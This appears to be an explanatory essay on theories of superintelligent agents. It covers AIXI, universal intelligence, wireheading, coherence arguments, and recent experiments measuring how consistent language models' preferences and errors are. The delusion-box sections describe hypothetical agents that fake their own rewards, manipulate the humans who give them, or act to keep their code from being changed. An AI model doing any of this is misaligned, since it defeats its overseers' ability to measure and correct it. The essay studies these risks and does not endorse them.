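A human who could beat every professional at Go would not keep losing to a trick that a novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation. People's skills in a field usually develop together, so we reasonably assume that a master has also learned the basics. KataGo shows that this assumption can fail for machines. It learned whatever helped it beat copies of itself, which apparently did not include recognising when a ring of stones is in danger.

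Go should also have been an easy place to fix the problem, because the rules are fixed, an opponent has few options on each turn, and the programs are far better than any human. If defences fail in Go, high average performance is weak evidence that a system will be reliable in medicine or finance, where far more can go wrong.

The comparison with superintelligence has limits, though. The KataGo that lost was a frozen copy that couldn't learn between games, whereas a person who loses to a trick will be on guard the next time. KataGo also can't take advice in words. A general system could read about the cyclic attack and look for similar gaps in its own play. A system with many weaknesses as basic as KataGo's, across many fields, would not be a superintelligence by the definitions used here. But a system could far exceed people in nearly every field and still have a few such gaps, and its owners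 might not find them before an opponent did.

### Proofs that people can check

Move 37 came without an explanation. Mathematics is different, because a proof has to give its reasons.

Genewein and colleagues list an AI-written proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture among the results of 2026. The proof is written for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. All of the reasoning is therefore written down, whether or not a person could have found it.

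People can follow some arguments that they had not managed to find. Finding a proof may mean searching through a vast number of possible arguments, while checking it only means following the one that worked. Language models' proofs are probably also easier to follow because the models learn from human writing and so use concepts that mathematicians already use. AlphaZero's ideas were not expressed in human terms, and researchers had to extract them from its network.

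But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century. They would see every part and still not know why it should cool a house, because they lack the necessary physics. They could learn the physics, given time and a teacher, or switch the machine on and feel the cold air. A superintelligence's plan for reorganising an economy might be just as puzzling and much more dangerous to test, and no proof checker could confirm that it would work.

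A computer can also certify a proof that no human has read, and mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true without knowing why.

The number of proofs may become a bigger obstacle than their difficulty. Genewein and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems have already generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Experts might be able to understand any one of them but would not have time to read them all.

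## The ideal goal-maximiser

Someone who knows that a chess program is built to win can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. Most classic descriptions of superintelligence apply this reasoning to the whole world. They describe what an ideal maximiser with a single utility function would do.

How a maximiser behaves depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb. Even a drone delivering pizza is dangerous if its map wrongly marks a highway as the customer's address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. A theory of the ideal maximiser therefore has to specify both how the agent learns and how it chooses.

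### AIXI, step by step

The best-developed theory of this kind describes an imaginary agent called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI deals with its world in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI starts with no knowledge of how its world works, and chooses each action as follows:

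1. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. Each program is a possible world.
2. It gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves the weight.
3. It discards every program that conflicts with what it has observed so far.
4. It works out the average total reward that each plan would earn across the remaining programs, counting each according to its weight, and takes the first action of the best plan.

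As a toy example of these steps, suppose the agent can press a left or a right button and only three worlds are possible.

| World | Which button pays a reward of 1 | Program length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always the left | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| B | Always the right | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| C | The left on the first press, the right from then on | 6 bits | 1/64 |

The weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The left button gives a reward on the first press in worlds A and C, so the agent presses it, expecting a reward with probability 9/11, or 82%. If the reward arrives, the agent rules out world B. The probability that the left button will give another reward is now 8/9, so the agent presses it again. If the second press gives no reward, only world C is left, and the agent presses the right button from then on.

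Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the full rule in one line. It is easier to read in two:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | The present cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward in cycle k |
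| q, ℓ(q) | A program that may be the agent's world, and its length in bits |
| U | A general-purpose computer that runs q, given the agent's actions, and outputs observations and rewards |
| W | The combined weight of all the programs that would produce this particular history |
| max(aₘ), Σ(oₘrₘ) | Pick the best action aₘ; add up over everything the world might return |
| arg max(aₖ) | The action aₖ that gives the highest total |

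The max and Σ signs alternate because the agent picks its actions but has to allow for every response, much as a chess player plans a move, considers the possible replies and plans the next move for each.

AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to earn more reward later, so it needs no separate drive for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues note that it stops exploring once it is sure enough about its world. AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable worlds, weighted in this way, but another agent may do better in a particular world.

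### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and put it in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards across all these environments, with more weight on the simple ones. Genewein and colleagues borrow this theoretical score for their scale from AGI to ASI.

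Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it learns simple regularities in almost any environment, so it scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI has the highest score that any agent could have.

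A high score does not guarantee success on any particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. A sensible player soon learns to say yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern might say no to that note and survive.

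The extra weight on simple environments is the most disputed part of the measure. Legg and Hutter defend it by pointing to test questions that ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but examiners count the simpler rule as the intelligent choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies between languages. This difference is at most a fixed number of bits for any two languages. Theorists often ignore it, but Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice. They also mention the criticism that an average over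 all computable worlds may be a poor guide to success in ours.

### Why nobody can build AIXI

No computer can run AIXI exactly. To weigh every program, AIXI would have to determine what each one eventually outputs, including programs that run for ever without producing anything, and no general method can identify those. Its planning would also require too much computation. With only two possible actions and two possible responses in each cycle, an agent that looked 50 cycles ahead would face 4⁵⁰ futures, or about 10³⁰.

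Researchers have built approximations of AIXI, including one that Hutter describes as learning noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Genewein and colleagues see a looser connection with language models, because a model that learns to predict vast amounts of text is learning to compress it, which is roughly what AIXI does when it favours short programs. Developers then add planning. But Genewein and colleagues concede that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

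AIXI's other major defect is that it can't represent itself as part of the world. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the DeepMind report, explained the consequences to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Such an agent can foresee that a falling anvil would crush its robot body, because the body is part of the world, but it assumes that nothing in the world can affect its thinking. Real programs run on hardware that people can unplug, and Orseau expects future AGIs to face a gigantic number of attempts to alter their code and memory.

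### An agent that predicts itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of its world. The agent forms beliefs about whole "universes" that include itself, so it predicts its own actions along with its observations. A universe may also contain other agents that are just as powerful. This creates a regress, because each agent has to predict another that is predicting it, and so on. The theory stops the regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs consult the oracle themselves.

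An agent that sees itself as part of the world may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate. Suppose that each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more, so standard game theory recommends it. Now suppose that the other player is a near-copy who will make the same choice with probability p:

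Expected points from cooperating: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Expected points from defecting: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p is more than 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). Two exact copies would therefore cooperate.

This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the orthodox alternative, each copy should defect because its choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning comes naturally to an agent that favours short programs. One description can cover two similar agents, so a universe that contains similar agents takes fewer bits to describe, and the agent gives it more weight at the start.

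The dispute matters for superintelligence because developers can run many copies of one AI. Two ideal maximisers with the same goals and information could still act differently if they followed different decision theories. The new agents are also idealised, so the theory corrects how AIXI models itself but doesn't show how to build such an agent.

### The delusion box

The formula for AIXI does not specify where the reward comes from. Designers might intend the reward to show that a job has gone well, but the agent maximises the number it receives. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examines what AIXI-like agents would do if they could control that number. The paper describes an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses and lets the agent change the incoming signals however it likes.

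An agent that maximises reward would set the box to report the maximum reward, 1, for ever. Ring and Orseau calculated how sure the agent has to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r the average reward the agent could earn honestly in a world with a box.

Value of using the box: at least P × 1

Value of not using it: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The first is greater than the second once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box is there. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

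The box stands for any shortcut to the reward, including changes to the hardware that delivers it. When a person gives out the rewards, the shortcut might be to manipulate or threaten that person, which Hutter lists among the behaviours researchers should study before they release an AIXI robot. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a chess-playing agent that alters its own reward sensor so that it always reports 1, whatever is happening on the board. *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a small demonstration in which an agent moves around a grid. One square lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every reward reads about 10¹⁶, so going there is the rational choice for a reward-maximiser. The designers built the grid to illustrate this reasoning, so it doesn't show how often real systems would behave this way.

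Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not "take drugs" in this sense, because it would lose future reward by dying early. But Ring and Orseau's agent can falsify its reward and still see the rest of the world clearly, so it need not neglect its safety. They also considered a world that could rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement was a "simpleton" program that always set the reward to 0, so the agent could keep its maximum reward only by keeping its original code. It behaved exactly like an agent whose sole purpose was to survive, although nobody had given it that purpose. This is a small, formal example of the wider argument that many different goals lead to self-preservation.

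*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. It also proposes avoiding the problem by defining utility over the agent's model of the outside world instead of over its inputs. Such an agent, if it valued a clean kitchen, would gain nothing by covering its camera with a picture of one, because its model would still contain the dirty kitchen. The designers would then have to specify what counts as a clean kitchen inside a model the agent had learned for itself.

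### An agent that wants to know

Ring and Orseau tested three other goals in the same setting. An agent whose goal was to reach a particular state of the world would use the box to fake evidence of success if that was quicker than doing the work. An agent whose goal was to predict its observations correctly would have the box show it something monotonous. Only the agent whose goal was to gain knowledge would avoid relying on the box.

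Orseau explains that an agent cannot fake knowledge for itself, because it already knows what any observations it programs will be and so learns nothing from them. A knowledge-seeking agent also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and using what it knows, because exploring is its goal. Orseau (2011) adds in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that this agent needs no teacher to give it rewards.

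The first version could mistake random noise for information and stare at an untuned television for ever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) describes a later version that ignores noise. It also avoids traps it could never escape, because a stuck agent can learn nothing more.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that, when programmed, these knowledge-seekers differ from the corresponding reward-maximiser only in their utility functions. Both kinds of agent learn and plan in the same way, although the reward-maximiser settles into a delusion of perfect reward while the knowledge-seeker investigates everything. A paperclip maximiser, the best-known imaginary superintelligence, would need only another change of utility function. Avoiding delusion does not make the knowledge-seeker safe, because its utility function takes no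 account of people except as something else to learn about.

### Four axioms and a money pump

So far the utility function has been an assumption. The usual argument that a superintelligence would really have one starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of various outcomes. An agent's choices fit the maximisation of some expected utility if, and only if, its preferences satisfy four axioms:

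- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

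The axioms make it possible to put numbers on preferences. The best outcome can have a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a weekend in Paris and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the weekend has a utility of 0.7.

People often break the independence axiom, as in the Allais paradox. Many would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers.

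Breaking the transitivity axiom can cost money. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with A:

It pays 1 cent to swap A for C.

It pays 1 cent to swap C for B.

It pays 1 cent to swap B for A.

The agent has A again and is 3 cents poorer. A trader who repeated the cycle a thousand times would make $30. Philosophers call this a money pump. Many writers on AI safety have concluded that a superintelligence would not let anyone exploit it like this, so it would satisfy the axioms and maximise expected utility.

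### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports that conclusion. The argument needs a proof that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy in some way it cares about and better off in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes only which preferences a utility function can represent, not whether agents with other preferences incur losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

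The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). An agent may have no preference between two things without valuing them equally. Suppose that someone can't choose between a valuable painting and a box of family letters. If they valued the two equally, adding a dollar to the painting would lead them to choose it. If they still can't choose, their preferences are incomplete.

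It seems a trader could exploit the gap. The painting's owner has no preference between it and the letters, whether or not the painting is scratched. They might therefore swap the perfect painting for the letters, and then swap the letters for the same painting with a scratch on it. They would end up with a scratched painting when they could have kept a perfect one.

But the owner can refuse the second swap. Thornley suggests a rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An owner who has given up the perfect painting would therefore refuse the scratched one and keep the letters. This doesn't go against the owner's preferences, because they never preferred the scratched painting to the letters. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows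 which trades are coming, the rule will also never make it act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen (2023) developed a formal rule with the same effect. It also notes that the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, by Gustafsson (2022), uses completeness to derive the other three axioms, so those axioms lose their support if the argument for completeness fails.

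Critics reply that Thornley sets an unusually strict standard for what counts as a coherence theorem, and that narrower results are easy to prove. For example, if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and no cycle of swaps can extract money from it, then its preferences cannot be circular. But this result also assumes completeness, because an agent that can price every swap has no gaps in its preferences.

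Thornley is right about what the theorems establish. A superintelligence with gaps in its preferences could be as hard to exploit as a perfect maximiser. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* shows how to describe such an agent mathematically, using a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent resembles a committee that prefers one option to another only when its members agree.

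### The creature that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that even if a superintelligence maximises expected utility, it does not follow that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal.

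Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the first premise with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, an agent that loses money in a money pump may simply enjoy swapping. Travellers who pay to fly to Paris and back end up where they began, but they haven't been exploited, because they wanted the trip.

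This also weakens a claim that AIXI is based on. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* starts from the observation that every task requiring intelligence can be expressed as maximising some expected utility. That is true, but a description that fits every task is not enough to predict what a system will do.

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but replies that it can still make some behaviour more likely. A system's inner workings can conflict with its behaviour even when an observer could invent a utility function that fits. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wanted good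 memberships and low prices, and weighed them differently each time, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways such a system might become more coherent. It might notice the waste and correct itself, its makers might correct it or select a better version, or more coherent systems might outcompete it. The result would probably resemble the original with less conflict. A program that sometimes traded ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen would be likely to settle on a rate of about twelve. It would be very unlikely to adopt one exact sequence of trades as its goal. The more coherent system would also pursue its goals more effectively because it would waste less.

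### How much pressure towards coherence

Grace's argument assumes a system that cares about results. The theorems do not establish that assumption, but training can produce such a system. Reinforcement learning that scores finished work will penalise a system that goes round in circles and give no reward to one that cares only about its own twitches. It is therefore reasonable to expect a superintelligence trained this way to avoid obvious money pumps, at least in the kinds of task it was trained on.

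The pressure works only where incoherence makes a system perform worse. KataGo became superhuman while keeping a basic blind spot, apparently because it was never penalised for it in games against itself. A harmless preference gap could last just as long, and Thornley's rule shows that many gaps need not do any harm. Even a system under heavy pressure could not become AIXI, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that trying to maximise is not always the best way for an agent to use limited resources.

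The ideal maximiser is still useful as a limiting case. It is a good guide to how a very capable system would act if it had a definite goal and enough was at stake for waste to matter, but a poor guide to what that goal would be or whether a single goal would govern everything the system did. Experiments are needed to find out how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models. Grace points out that the pressure cannot be overwhelming, since humans have been exposed to it for hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox.

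## Whether behaviour grows more consistent as ability grows

If the pressure towards coherence is strong, AI systems should act more like the ideal maximiser as they become more capable. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, predicted the opposite. Later experiments partly support both views, mainly because they measure different kinds of consistency.

### The hot-mess theory

Many warnings about superintelligence assume that a far more intelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue one well-defined goal more consistently than any person or organisation does. Sohl-Dickstein doubts this because people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, undermine their own plans and keep changing their minds. According to the "hot mess" theory, more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

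The two predictions imply different disasters. A supercoherent machine with a slightly wrong goal might seize power to achieve it. A hot mess would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident, for example by getting distracted while running a power station.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a small survey of researchers in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five people sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank lower on coherence.

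The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question about coherence differently. They may also have mistaken goals they didn't understand for a lack of goals. As Sohl-Dickstein points out, a crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

Even a truly incoherent AI could be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 60% of it scores 6, while one with an ability of 100 that applies only 30% scores 30. In an online discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader objected that its reassuring conclusion needs an extra premise, that a stronger agent can harm a weaker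 one only if it is also more coherent. That premise looks false, since people have wiped out many animals whose aims were much simpler than ours.

### Two kinds of error

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced the survey with measurements of AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

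Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. In others, the models tried to repair real software, and automatic tests checked the results. The models also answered questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to one question about disconnection almost every time.

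Models like these write out their reasoning before they answer. In every experiment, errors became more incoherent as the reasoning, or the series of actions, grew longer. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but were about equally accurate. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, a weaker effect than that of longer attempts.

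Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens, but they note that random errors usually accumulate unless something corrects them. For instance, a system with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without one.

The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

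### A larger share of a smaller total

A rise in error-incoherence doesn't necessarily mean more accidents. Suppose a weaker system has a total error of 0.4, of which 25% is variance, and a more capable one has a total error of 0.1, of which 80% is variance. The more capable system has a larger share of variance in its error, but its variance is lower, at 0.08 compared with 0.1.

| | Weaker system | Abler system | Abler system, average of eight attempts |
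|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 80% | 33% |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If we loosely treat these numbers as failure rates, the weaker system fails erratically in 100 of every 1,000 tasks and the more capable one in 80. Error-incoherence more than triples only because consistent failures fall much faster, from 300 to 20. The total number of erratic failures could still rise if people gave the more capable system more work. At the same rate, it would fail erratically in 800 of 10,000 tasks.

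The last column shows the effect of ensembling, or combining several attempts. When the team averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. Averaging eight attempts therefore cuts a variance of 0.08 to 0.01. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a database or sent a payment can't average that action over several attempts.

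A superintelligence could still consistently pursue the wrong goal. The tasks had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, greater ability will remove the other errors and leave a system that reliably does what its developers mistakenly rewarded.

### Objections to the measure

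*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100% despite making hardly any errors. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to play at random, so even a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game.

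The team accepted part of this. One member suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency", and in a revised blog post Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Another member defended drawing conclusions about superintelligence, saying that trends in small models have often continued in much larger ones. The same member also argued that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any wrong goals it pursues are less likely to be the same across copies or over time.

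*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more technical problem. For multiple-choice questions, the formula counts nearly all error as variance whenever the model's most common answer is correct. A model that is right eight times out of nine has an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. As models become more accurate, their error-incoherence can rise even if they change their answers less often.

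They then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models can be less coherent. It weakens the finding about long reasoning less, because the longer and shorter attempts at each question were about equally accurate.

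### Fitting choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, then showed 23 models pairs of them and made the models choose one from each pair. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate how likely a model was to choose one outcome over the other.

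Next, they looked for the utility function that best matched these probabilities. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency:

Probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns the gap between the two outcomes' utilities into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit to thousands of choices means a single ranking explains most of them.

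The fit improved steadily with model size. The largest models had circular preferences, of the kind a money pump exploits, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

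Later experiments confirmed the basic pattern but also found some inconsistencies. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used to fit them. But the models' stated preferences did not predict how they behaved on real tasks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also finds almost no circular preferences, but models do worse on another condition, that adding a third option should not change the choice between the first two.

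A forced choice can also make a model seem to have a preference. In some of the questions, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. Graham and colleagues point to an experiment by Ariba Khan and others in which GPT-4o was also offered a neutral option and chose it every time.

### Improving an option step by step

Someone who would rather have a small pay rise than an extra week's holiday should also prefer a large pay rise to the extra week. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models' preferences are consistent in this way. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from *Utility Engineering*, arranged from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable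 one.

On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step series passed without a dip. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the worst was 10.1%, from a model with pretraining only. When the models directly compared two versions of the same statement, their choice of the better one matched the intended order about 97% of the time.

The larger models were not always more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full-size GPT-5.4, whether or not the models could reason first. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and raised the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it did not help every model. The models were also much more consistent on saving lives and species than on religion or personal freedom.

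This test is strict, because a single dip fails the whole series. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of series would pass, close to the average result. A model can therefore get more than nine steps in ten right and still fail on many ladders. This is why Ajayi and colleagues found so many failures even though a simple statistical model based on a statement's position on its ladder predicted the AI models' choices well.

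### Several rankings in one model

Some inconsistency may come from a model switching between sets of preferences that are each coherent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven freely downloadable models to compare jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

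A single ranking with random noise could not explain the pattern of such cycles, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of almost five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. For jokes, however, Gemma's choices required about three. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models may acquire several systems of values from the text of millions of authors who disagree. If so, the average of many answers can look stable while individual users receive advice based on different values.

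The same problem affects assistants that estimate what a customer wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined six models' numerical judgments about flights, flats and hotels, such as how much someone would pay. No single utility function could accurately reproduce these judgments.

### Asking the same question twenty times

A model's answers can vary without showing real inconsistency if the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the answers. Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both cases by using 175 short questions that have a clear answer or high stakes, such as whether it is safe to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, then had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, group the answers so that no one could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

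Entropy measures the spread of answers and is 0 when all 20 answers agree. The 16 mainstream models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06, equivalent to 1.06 positions per question. "Finetuned" models, which researchers had trained further on narrow material to study misalignment, were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code had an entropy of 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

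Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for a misaligned AI with a stable goal. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that some of these models are a poor guide to how that kind of AI would behave, because they do not keep to one identity or set of aims. In two of the finetuned models, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored the original level of consistency.

The mainstream models' low scores do not show that they are coherent in general. Developers train assistants to give consistent answers to questions like these, and Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions.

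### Do a model's probabilities agree?

A maximiser needs consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the beliefs of seven models from late 2026. Suppose a model thinks a news source has a 60% chance of being careful, and that its report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if the source is careless. The model should then put the overall chance that the report is true at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and checked whether the numbers were consistent.

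The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were off by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Three others, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Averaging repeated answers would not remove these. In every model, larger inconsistencies were associated with less accurate answers, so a user could sometimes spot an unreliable answer without knowing the correct one.

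Potash's comparison found no link between longer reasoning and less consistent probabilities, either between models or when the same model answered a reworded question. This does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who measured the share of a model's errors that was random, not whether its answers to different questions agreed. Potash's comparison covers only 95 sets of records, most of them about small, self-contained problems.

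### How all the results can be true

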